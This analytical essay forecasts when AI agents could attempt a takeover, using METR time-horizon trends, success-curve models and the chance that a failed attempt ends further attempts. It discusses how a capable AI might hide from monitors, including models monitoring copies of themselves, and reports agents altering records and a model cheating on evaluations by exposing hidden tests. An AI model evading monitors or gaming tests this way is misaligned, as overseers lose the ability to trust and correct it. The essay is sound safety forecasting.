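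EleutherAI also asked how well the observed rate of misbehaviour predicts the outcome. Of the futures it sampled, 35% end well. That share is 60% if observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's by the time AI contributes as much as humans to AI development, and 29% if it is higher. But for every sampled future that ends well, there is one that ends badly in which the observed rate stays within two percentage points indefinitely. An observed rate that hasn't risen is therefore encouraging, but it doesn't prove that developers are catching all misbehaviour.

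When EleutherAI modelled the abrupt misalignment in *AI 2027*, observed misbehaviour rose before it fell, because new uncooperative systems have to operate for a while before they can develop better ways to hide. This supports a high chance that developers will notice if an AI turns against them abruptly, and a lower chance if the problem grows slowly from many small failures.

The results depend on several numbers that nobody has measured well, including how readily uncooperative behaviour spreads. The central estimate assumes that all misbehaviour is self-propagating, which EleutherAI admits isn't true today. If only a tenth of it is, the uncooperative share ends up at around 1.5% instead of 25%. The model also leaves out policy changes, so it can't show how governments or companies would respond to the trend. It predicts that newer audits will find misbehaviour that older ones missed in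 the same models, and EleutherAI found some support for this in documents that Anthropic publishes about its models. This pattern is further evidence that the known cases are incomplete.

### Why a takeover attempt might be different

Humans might be more likely to notice a takeover attempt than they were to notice the incidents of 2026. A takeover involves many more actions, some of them in public, and monitoring has expanded since July. In November OpenAI said that it monitored its frontier models in most settings, including all internal use with access to tools. A company would also have far more reason to delete an AI it knew was seeking power than one it had caught cheating on a test.

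But an AI capable of takeover would probably be much better at hiding than the agents METR studied. The agents in the July incident experimented with altering records to conceal how they had completed their tasks, but many discussed their plans openly on a message board. An AI that understood the monitoring might avoid that mistake. Companies also mostly use their own models as monitors, so a misaligned model might be monitoring copies of itself. 80,000 Hours suggests testing whether the monitor reports invented examples of misbehaviour, though a capable monitor might recognise the test.

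Stopping the AI for good could also get harder as people come to depend on it. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. Shutting them all down would then remove part of the defence along with the threat. OpenAI also expects many models from other developers, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon. That would lower d if any of those models shared the failed AI's aims.

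This evidence leaves a wide range for d. One forecaster might expect a capable AI to hide half of its failures, and expect humans to end further attempts in only 10% of the cases they notice, because similar models are running elsewhere. Then d is 5%, and a 90% overall chance of success requires about a 31% chance on each attempt. Another forecaster might expect humans to notice 95% of failures, because serious attempts would be conspicuous, and to stop the AI for good in 80% of those cases. Then d is 76%, and the AI needs about an 87% chance on each attempt. The events of 2026 don't rule out either view. The two forecasters disagree far more about whether humans would stop further attempts after noticing a failure than about whether they would notice it.

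## Converting the 50% horizon to other success rates

The forecaster who puts d, the chance that a failure is final, at 5% needs the date when an attempt would have about a 31% chance of success, and the one who puts it at 76% needs the date for about 87%. METR's trend gives a date only for 50%. To convert it, they have to know how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, which they can't work out from the 50% horizon alone. An agent with a ten-hour horizon would complete ten-hour tasks half the time, but its chance of completing a 100-hour plan would be about 0.1%, 3% or 14%, depending on which of the three curves that researchers have fitted to METR's results they use.

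### Three success curves

In each formula below, T is the plan length, h is the 50% horizon and p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds.

The simplest curve comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*. Ord assumed that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, measured in human working time, however far it has already got. The hazard rate, which is the chance of failing in the next unit of task time given no failure so far, is then constant. The horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance:

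p = 2^(−T/h).

An agent with a ten-hour horizon completes 20-hour tasks 25% of the time and 30-hour tasks 12.5% of the time. Ord pictures a task as a chain of subtasks, each of which the agent has to get through. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The curve has no parameter except h, and solving for it gives

h = T / log₂(1/p).

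Hamilton (2026) used a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rate change as the task goes on:

p = exp(−ln 2 × (T/h)^κ).

The parameter κ (kappa) sets the direction of the change. At κ = 1 the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. Below 1 the hazard falls, so an agent that has survived the early part of a task becomes less likely to fail. Above 1 it rises, as it does for a car part that wears out. The required horizon is

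h = T × (ln 2 / ln(1/p))^(1/κ).

METR itself fits a log-logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + (T/h)^β).

Here β (beta) sets how steeply success falls with length. It is easiest to understand in terms of odds. Each time a task doubles in length, the agent's odds of success fall by a factor of 2^β, so with β at 1 they halve. Solving for the horizon gives

h = T × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β).

The table shows how many times the 50% horizon must double, starting from the length of the plan, to reach each success rate. It uses values of κ and β from the middle of the published estimates. A negative number means a horizon shorter than the plan is enough.

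| Required chance of success (p) | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.7 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.7 | −2.5 | −4.0 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 6.1 | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| 99.9% | 9.4 | 13.5 | 12.5 |

To have a 90% chance of completing a 40-hour plan, an agent needs a 50% horizon of about 260 hours if the hazard is constant, and about 600 hours if success follows a Weibull or log-logistic curve. For a 10% chance, it needs 12 hours with a constant hazard, 7 hours on the Weibull curve and less than 3 hours on the log-logistic curve. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the agent reaches a 90% chance 2.6 years after it reaches a 10% chance with a constant hazard, 3.7 years after on the Weibull curve and 4.6 years after on the log-logistic curve. So the more gradually success falls with task length, the more the forecast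 date depends on the required success rate, and therefore on what happens after a failed attempt.

On the log-logistic curve, this dependence takes a simple form. If attempts are independent, the odds that the AI needs on one attempt are d times the odds it needs overall, so

h = T × (d × Q / (1 − Q))^(1/β).

Halving d makes the date earlier by 1/β doublings, regardless of the plan length or the overall chance Q. If β is 0.8, the shift is 1.25 doublings, or almost nine months if each doubling takes seven months. On the other two curves, the shift also depends on Q.

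The Weibull and log-logistic columns are similar above 50% only for the κ and β used here. A log-logistic curve that is as steep at 50% as the Weibull curve with κ = 0.7 has a β of about 0.97. It requires 6.8 extra doublings for a 99% chance of success, while the Weibull curve requires 8.7.

### From a constant hazard to a falling one

Ord estimated how much later agents would meet stricter standards if the horizon doubled every seven months. The 80% horizon would reach any given length about a year after the 50% horizon did. The delay would be about two years for the 90% horizon, four for the 99% horizon and six for the 99.9% horizon, with two more years for each additional nine. Ord rounded these figures up. The 99.9% delay, for example, is 9.4 doublings, or about five and a half years. On the Weibull curve in the table, it would be almost eight years.

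Ord argued for a constant hazard mainly because it was simple. His curve fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own, better for some agents and worse for others, with one parameter instead of two. He hadn't compared them with a formal statistical test, and he noticed that the results for humans didn't match. People completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours. Twelve hours is eight half-lives, so a constant hazard would predict 0.4%. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, which is the figure for six hours.) People might be better than agents at correcting earlier mistakes, or the average might combine skilled people, who rarely fail, with less skilled ones, who fail early.

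Hamilton came to the question from cancer research. A blue whale has far more cells than a person and lives longer, but its cancer rate isn't correspondingly higher, probably because large animals evolved better ways of suppressing errors. He wanted to know whether AI agents become similarly robust over long tasks. He estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. With a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, a κ of 0.37 gives a 22% success rate at 12 hours, which fits the human results that had puzzled Ord.

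Better models had a lower hazard throughout, but their κ was no closer to the human value. Hamilton warned against drawing strong conclusions from this, because he was estimating two related parameters from limited data. He also couldn't show that the Weibull curve was better than METR's log-logistic curve. Each curve was the better fit for seven of the models, and a combined analysis slightly favoured METR's.

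In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord accepted that his earlier hypothesis was probably wrong. He wasn't persuaded by the fit alone, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but by κ being significantly below 1 for every model. With κ below 1, agents would do better than he had predicted on tasks longer than their horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

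Ord was still puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% one. A more human-like κ would have explained this, but the model's estimated κ was much like that of other agents. He suspected noise, since there isn't much data on any single model.

The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. Ord notes that Hamilton's Weibull fits give a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as the log-logistic fits do. The difference is 4.3 doublings, or two and a half years at seven months per doubling. Ord considers the Weibull slightly more plausible before seeing any data, but calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". A forecaster who is sure of the Weibull still has to choose κ. As κ rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the extra doublings needed for a 90% chance of success fall from 4.5 to 3.0, and those needed for 99% fall from 10.2 to 6.8.

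### Why a falling curve doesn't prove a falling hazard

Ord noted in a footnote to his original essay that if some tasks are easier than others of the same length, the average hazard across them can appear to fall even when it is constant within each task.

If an agent's half-life is one hour on half of all tasks and eight hours on the rest, it fails about 29% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate on nine-hour tasks is only about 9% lower, in relative terms, than on eight-hour tasks, so the ninth hour seems to carry much less risk than the first. This happens even though the agent is no more careful, because it almost never completes the hard tasks at that length and nearly all of its successes are on easy ones.

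Zhao shows that any log-logistic curve with β at or below 1, and any Weibull curve with κ at or below 1, could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same curves could also come from tasks whose hazard rises. Hamilton's estimates therefore describe how success varies across tasks, but they can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works through a task.

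Repeated runs can avoid this problem. If the hazard within a task is constant, completing a four-hour task twice is as likely as completing an eight-hour task of the same kind once, which is about 25% in the example. If the hazard rises, a single eight-hour run is harder than two four-hour runs because it includes later hours, when failure is more likely. Zhao therefore estimated how many times as long a task must be for one success on it to be as unlikely as two successes on the original. A factor of two indicates a constant hazard, a smaller factor a rising one, and a larger factor a falling one.

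No agent in METR's two public data releases had a 95% interval entirely above two, so Zhao found no evidence of a falling hazard. In the older release, the five leading agents had factors of about 1.2 to 1.35 when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, and all five intervals lay below two.

The newer release is less clear. Nine of the ten leading agents had intervals below two when Zhao used every pair of runs on all the tasks. But for some of those tasks, METR's staff had estimated the human time instead of measuring it. When Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten intervals lay below two. Across all eligible agents, the median factor was about 1.6 on the full set, 1.7 on the timed tasks and almost exactly 2 on the estimated ones. The full set's figure is lower than either part's, so some of the apparent rise may come from combining the two kinds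 of task.

Zhao's test also requires assumptions that can't be checked against METR's data. Repeated runs of a task must be independent given its difficulty, and difficulty must vary as much among short tasks as among long ones. METR's decisions to rerun tasks must not have depended on their results. The conclusion about rising hazards also requires the overall curve to be log-logistic. Even then, the result describes progress through a task only if an eight-hour task behaves like a one-hour task that continues for another seven hours. Otherwise, a factor below two could just mean that difficulty for the agent grows faster than human working time.

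*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), which measured reliability step by step, also reports an accelerating hazard. It recommends assuming a shorter achievable horizon than a constant failure rate per step would imply. Its projections also illustrate the effect of averaging. Projected success falls only from 42% at eight steps to 24% at a hundred, whereas a single agent with the study's average reliability of 0.61 per step would succeed only 2% of the time at eight steps. The projections presumably average over agents or settings with very different reliability.

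If the plan is like the tasks behind the overall curve, a takeover forecaster can read a success rate from that curve without settling any of this. Whether the hazard rises or falls matters more for d, because humans are less likely to notice early failures than late ones. A falling hazard would lower d by making more of the failures early, and a rising hazard would raise it.

Zhao also summarises an October 2026 preprint in which Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data. According to its title, the trend in 50% horizons barely depends on which account is right, but "every high-reliability forecast does".

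### Estimating β from pairs of horizons

METR reports both a 50% and an 80% horizon for its agents, and on the log-logistic curve the two together determine β. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). Rearranging gives

β = 2 / log₂(50% horizon / 80% horizon).

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which implies a β between 0.77 and 1.0. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its β is 1.0. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, and Kwa later mentioned an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for an agent he took to be Opus 4.5. These figures imply a β of about 0.7, though they may come from different versions of the tests.

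Claude Mythos Preview provides only an upper limit on β, because its 50% horizon of 16 hours is a lower bound. If its 80% horizon were three hours (an invented figure), β would be at most 0.83. With the same 80% horizon and a true 50% horizon of 32 hours, β would be 0.59.

In these figures, β appears to fall as agents improve, and Zhao's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 is even lower, at 0.61. If β does fall, reliable agents would arrive later, and so would any takeover that requires a high chance of success. With β at 0.6 instead of 1.0, going from a 50% to a 90% chance of success takes 5.3 doublings instead of 3.2, which adds about 15 months if each doubling takes seven months.

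There are good reasons to doubt the decline. Zhao's fits give the same agent, Opus 4.5, a β of 1.0 on METR's older set of tasks and 0.8 on the newer one. In a 2026 research note for METR, Alexander Barry identified two things that can make the curve look too shallow.

One is that agents occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. The log-logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve to allow for them. Barry altered the Opus 4.6 results so that the agent succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the agent's estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The two new horizons imply a β of about 0.9, up from about 0.6.

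Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. Barry estimates that four-fifths of individual timed attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that four-fifths of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Correcting for these errors might lower the 50% horizons of leading agents by around 30% and raise their 80% horizons by around 20%. For Opus 4.6, this would bring β to about 0.8. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out either a 60% reduction in the 50% horizon or no reduction at all. It would give a later date to a forecaster who requires a 50% success rate and a slightly earlier date to one who requires 80%.

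METR's note also compares how well different curves predict an agent's results on groups of tasks left out of the fit. A log-logistic curve with the same β for every agent did best. The Weibull and several other versions of the log-logistic came next, with similar results. It therefore seems better to use one β for all agents than to project a decline from a few noisy estimates. The trends up to early 2025 are consistent with a constant β. If β had been falling, 80% horizons would have grown more slowly than 50% horizons, but Kwa and colleagues found that both doubled about every 205 days.

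### Tasks of the same length that differ in difficulty

When tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, an 80% horizon can mean either the length at which an agent has an 80% chance on the task of middle difficulty or the length at which its average chance across tasks is 80%. Suppose an agent's chances on five one-hour tasks are 99%, 95%, 80%, 40% and 10%. Its 80% horizon is one hour by the first definition but shorter by the second, because its average chance on the one-hour tasks is only 65%.

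Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, calls these the "typical" and "marginal" horizons. He reanalysed METR's data with a model like those that examiners use for school tests, which estimates each task's difficulty and each agent's ability. The two horizons coincide at 50%, but Moss found that they differed by roughly a factor of ten at 80%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical 80% horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one was 48 seconds, while METR's figure was 15 minutes. He concluded that METR's 80% figures overstated what agents could do by about a factor of ten.

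If the horizon keeps growing exponentially, Moss's central date for an 80% chance of success on month-long tasks is February 2029 for a typical task and October 2030 for one picked at random. If growth accelerates, this 20-month gap shrinks to between 11 and 14 months.

In the comments, Kwa and Barry disputed the comparison. METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, including the hard ones, so its horizon is already closer to the marginal kind. Moss agreed that he had been wrong to call it typical, but he doubted that it was really marginal either. Barry had built a similar model that also used the marginal definition, and its result was in the opposite direction from Moss's factor of ten, with 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in the estimated human times as real differences in difficulty.

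The marginal horizon is still the right one for a takeover forecast, because nobody knows whether the plan would be easy or hard for its length. METR's tasks are mostly software-based and may understate the spread in difficulty, since METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A plan might combine hacking, which agents are good at, with managing a conspiracy, which they might be bad at. If forecasters are less sure how hard such a plan is than how hard a software task is, they should use a shallower curve (a lower β).

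Nguyen and Fithian questioned another part of METR's method, the assumption that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. When they let the data determine the relationship, difficulty hardly changed between two and 30 minutes and rose almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Their two models predicted results better than the shared-β curve on all 12 measures they used.

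The improvement was mostly for older agents with horizons of two to 15 minutes. For the strongest agents, the new curves nearly match the old one, so the finding changes little about current horizons. But it matters for long plans, because Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond the suite's longest tasks, at about 30 hours. If a month of work were barely harder than a week, agents would become capable of both at about the same time, and the conversions in the table would give dates that are too late. If difficulty rose suddenly, the dates would be too early.

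### Success rates beyond the reach of the tests

Kwa and colleagues say that they don't have enough data to measure horizons confidently at very high success rates such as 95%. To be 95% confident that an agent succeeds more than 99% of the time, researchers would have to see 299 independent runs without a failure. METR has 228 tasks of all lengths. Running each one eight times doesn't provide enough independent runs, because runs on the same task usually have the same result.

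The tasks would also have to be very short. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, the table implies a 99% horizon of about ten minutes if the hazard is constant and about two minutes on the other curves. To find out which curve is right, researchers would therefore need hundreds of different tasks that take people only a few minutes. Hamilton estimates that measuring failure rates around one in ten thousand would require more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. Success on short tasks would still be weak evidence of 99% reliability over a month, because an agent could complete all of them and still lose track of a long one.

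The success rate may also have a ceiling that no horizon can overcome. Studies of human reliability suggest that people fail even trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. Barry tried a version of METR's curve capped at 99.5%, and it predicted results about as well as the original. With that cap and β at 0.8, a 99% chance of success takes 9.5 extra doublings instead of 8.3. A 99.9% chance would be impossible at any horizon, so an AI that waited for those odds might never act.

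Low success rates are just as hard to test for the best agents. With a 12-hour horizon, the agent's success rate would fall to 10% on tasks of 40 hours, 67 hours or 187 hours, depending on the curve, and METR has no tasks that long. The curves differ greatly at very low success rates. With a log-logistic curve and a β of 1.0, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would complete about one in 170 month-long plans. With a constant hazard, its chance of completing one would be less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. A forecaster who expects failures to go unobserved, and so requires only a 1% chance per attempt, relies entirely on this part of the curve. An early date that depends on the log-logistic tail deserves little confidence, because that tail implies that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an agent from early 2025, was already more than halfway to the required chance.

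Forecasts are more reliable for success rates between 20% and 80%, where Hamilton found that the Weibull and log-logistic fits give almost the same horizons. The 50% horizon itself is uncertain, though. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, a range of three and a half doublings. *How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) points out that the original suite had only 14 tasks of one to four hours, the range of the best horizons during 2025. But an error in h shifts the dates for all success rates by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the gap between the dates of two forecasters who use the same agent and trend.

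If the horizon doubles every seven months, the forecasters who need 31% and 87% success rates get dates about 22 months apart with a constant hazard, 31 with the Weibull curve, and 34 with the log-logistic curve.

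## Projecting the horizon trend

Those gaps assume that the horizon doubles every seven months. If it doubles every four months, the two forecasters' dates both come sooner and are only 13 to 19 months apart. To estimate when AI will reach a required horizon, a forecaster needs a starting horizon and a doubling time, and forecasters can disagree about both given METR's results.

### How METR draws the trend line

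Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against the model's announcement date and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this scale means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time. The models ranged from GPT-2 in 2019, with a horizon of two seconds, to o3 in early 2025, with a horizon of 110 minutes. The fitted line shows the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

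They trust the slope more than any one model's horizon. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a suite that happened to contain easy ones would lengthen every model's horizon, raising the whole line without changing its slope much. This error would still affect a forecast date, which depends on the line's height as well as its slope.

### Readings that don't mix

METR has published three sets of horizons that don't quite match. The original suite had 170 tasks. METR moved to a suite of 228 tasks in January 2026 (METR, 2026) and corrected a mistake in its curve fitting on 3 March. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, 5 hours 20 minutes on the new one, and about 4.9 hours after the correction. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes when the suite changed.

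The mistake was a penalty in the fitting procedure that made every curve slightly too shallow. For the strongest agents, whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite, a shallower curve crosses 50% success at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and changed older models' horizons less. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

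The corrected figures below come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source whose author read them from METR's data file on 6 October 2026.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 |
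| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9 to 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1 to 12.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 |

METR describes the last figure only as "at least 16 hours". Comparing that figure with the uncorrected 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 would give growth of 20%, but growth is 45% on like-for-like figures.

Opus 4.6 had about twice the horizon of its rivals. That result might have been a fluke, but Mythos Preview then had an even longer horizon. METR logged its last new horizon on 8 May, and in October Metavert found no later update. A forecast made in late 2026 therefore has to start from models released in the spring.

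### Seven months, four months or three

| Doubling time | 95% interval | Period | Data behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 166 to 240 | 2019 to early 2025 | Original suite, as first published |
| 196 days | 162 to 223 | 2019 to late 2025 | Original suite, with later models |
| 165 days | 129 to 211 | Since 2023 | Original suite |
| 131 days | 107 to 161 | Since 2023 | New suite, January 2026 |
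| 129 days | 104 to 158 | Since 2023 | New suite, corrected, with models to spring 2026 |
| 89 days | Not given | Since 2024 | New suite, January 2026 |

The later the starting year, the faster the growth. This is consistent with a real speed-up, but some of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. The new suite cut the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, with mostly the same models, because it lowered the measured horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 and raised those of recent models. The estimate since 2024 also fell, from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

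Errors in the human times could also look like acceleration. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and staff estimated the rest. In a January note for METR, Kwa relays a colleague's warning that a consistent error in the long tasks would distort the apparent acceleration during 2025.

Something similar seems to have happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days there, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. The people who estimated the repair times had underestimated the easiest repairs, which shortened the horizons of weak models and made later progress look faster.

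Most later estimates put the doubling time at about four months. METR's corrected trend since 2023 gives 4.2 months. In April 2026, the AI Futures Project revised its estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland). These estimates aren't independent, since the forecasters relied mainly on METR's data. I would still use four months for the current pace and seven for a return to the long-run pace. The 89-day figure covers too short a period to support a forecast several years ahead.

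### From a required horizon to a date

The wait for a required horizon H is D × log₂(H / h₀), where D is the doubling time and h₀ is the best horizon on the starting date. Going from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026 to the 167 hours needed for the month-long plan requires a 13.9-fold increase, or 3.8 doublings. That takes 15 months, until May 2027, if the horizon doubles every four months, and 27 months, until April 2028, if it doubles every seven.

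| Required 50% horizon | D = 89 days | D = 4 months | D = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | July 2026 | September 2026 | February 2027 |
| 167 hours | January 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |
| 2,000 hours | November 2027 | July 2028 | May 2030 |

If the required horizon equals the plan length, these are the dates when an AI would have even odds of completing the plan in one attempt.

Starting from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026 hardly changes the result. It gives May 2027 and March 2028 for the month-long plan.

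Starting from the original trend line changes the forecast date much more. Kwa and colleagues' central date for a 167-hour horizon was mid-2029, over a year later than the table's date for a similar doubling time, because Opus 4.6 was already far above their line. The line is the better starting point if Opus 4.6 was above it by luck, but Mythos Preview makes that less likely. If growth had really sped up, the latest models are the better starting point.

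These dates are for publicly available models. According to Metavert, METR judged that companies' best internal models probably had horizons of 16 hours or more in February and March 2026, when the best public model had a horizon of 12 hours. An AI could attempt a takeover from inside its developer before release, and the gap between internal and public models alone would make each date about two months earlier on the faster trend.

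### Where the measurements run out

On the four-month trend, the best horizon should have passed 40 hours in September 2026. METR's suite couldn't show whether it had, because only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, as The Decoder reports, and none takes more than 30. In its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated, meaning that few tasks were left that the best agents couldn't do.

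Near that ceiling, a few tasks can change the estimate a lot. In his March note for METR, Alexander Barry recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that METR has made public. The horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, while most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of research-engineering tasks, including one that Opus 4.5 had never completed and Opus 4.6 always did. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR ran simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be unusually good at that kind of work. Even so, starting from the lower figure delays the projected date of a one-month horizon by three months on the faster trend and five on the slower one.

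As a cruder check, Barry counted every task above eight hours as exactly eight, because the longest tasks are the most likely to have human times that are too high. Recent models' horizons fell by only 10% to 15%, so a few badly overestimated tasks can't explain why those horizons are so long. When he left out the public tasks and also corrected for errors in the human times, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped to 5 hours 20 minutes. That delays the one-month date by five months at the faster pace or eight at the slower. It might also mean slower growth, because the same corrections barely affect most older models. The corrected horizon is still just inside METR's published interval for Opus 4.6, and Barry thinks the choice of tasks matters more than any of these choices of method.

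Cheating causes an even larger spread. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with its standard setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Excluding the runs with cheating raises the horizon to 71 hours and widens the interval to 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no results. If cheating counts as success, the horizon exceeds 270 hours, and the one-month milestone had already been reached by June 2026.

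METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on further test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That is a sensible way to assess one model, but the judgement can't count as new evidence for the trend because it was partly based on the trend.

I think the 11.3 hours is closer to what a takeover forecast needs, though the choice isn't obvious. An AI that reads the answer to a test hasn't shown that it could do the work, and it would have no answer to read when planning a takeover. But the 11.3 hours gives Sol no credit for its skill at finding loopholes, and finding software bugs could help an AI seize power. Other models have the same problem. Metavert reports that in METR's spring review of company models, at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

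### Growth that speeds up or slows down

An AI that could do projects of any length better than people would have an infinite time horizon. Doubling at a steady rate never reaches infinity, so if such an AI ever arrives, the doublings must get faster at some point. A speedup is plausible because a person who can run a ten-year project presumably already has most of the skills for a twenty-year one.

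The AI Futures Project includes this possibility in its forecasting model. One parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, and changing it alone can move the model's date for the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. Separately, the model includes AI speeding up AI research, which also steepens the trend. In his January note for METR, Kwa agreed there is a good argument for eventual acceleration, but pointed out that there is little data on how strong it would be.

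A simple version shows why the effect is so large. Suppose each doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Then n doublings take

D × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

months, where D is now the length of the first doubling. The table starts from 12 hours, with a first doubling of four months.

| Each doubling takes | Months to 167 hours | Months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last (r = 0.9) | 13 | 22 |
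| The same time | 15 | 30 |
| 10% more time than the last (r = 1.1) | 17 | 41 |

The three paths differ by four months for a month-long plan and by 19 months for a year-long plan. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months, so the horizon would become infinite in June 2029. The shape of the growth therefore matters most to forecasters who choose a long plan or require a very high success rate, because either choice means many more doublings.

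The main argument that the trend will slow is that companies can't keep increasing the computing power they use for AI as quickly as they have. Kwa and colleagues expected slower growth in computing power to slow the growth in horizons too, although better algorithms could make up for part of it. A more specific argument concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post about the January figures, puts recent growth in horizons at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company can multiply that spending quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget.

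If the doubling time goes from four months back to seven at the end of 2026, the horizon reaches 167 hours in August 2027. That is only three months later than without the slowdown, because most of the doublings needed have already happened. The horizon reaches 2,000 hours in September 2029 instead of July 2028.

Past results can't show which growth curve is right. Moss fitted four curves to METR's data on models up to GPT-5.2. One was a steady exponential, two accelerated and one levelled off. All four fitted about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely, and the one that levelled off almost never reached a one-month horizon. Kwa suggested that data on models from before 2023 would help distinguish the curves. Moss added that data and the fits were still nearly tied, though a single smooth curve didn't fit the change of pace around 2024 well.

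METR says on its tracker that an exponential fits much better than linear or hyperbolic growth. It did not compare Moss's accelerating curves, which are gentler than the hyperbolic one. METR also rejects a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. But the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, as METR notes, so tiny changes in the data give very different estimates of the ceiling. A forecaster who prefers one path has to defend it with arguments about computing power and automated research.

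### What software tasks leave out

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, a computer can score them, and nobody is trying to make the agent fail. Five of the original tasks came closer to conflict by having agents write code that could withstand an adversary, but that is still far from facing an opponent who watches what the agent does and changes tactics.

Kwa and colleagues looked for the effect of such differences by rating their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources, novelty and changing surroundings. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length. But they improved at a similar rate on both, and the researchers saw no plateau on the messier ones.

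If that holds for takeover plans, messiness delays the date by a fixed number of doublings. A plan as hard as a clean task ten times its length would need 3.3 extra doublings, which is 13 months at four months per doubling and 23 at seven. Ten is only an example, but factors of that size occur. Kwa reports in a note for METR that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because agents perceive images poorly. A plan limited by that skill would come 21 to 27 months later at four months per doubling. For mathematics, horizons are about the same as for software.

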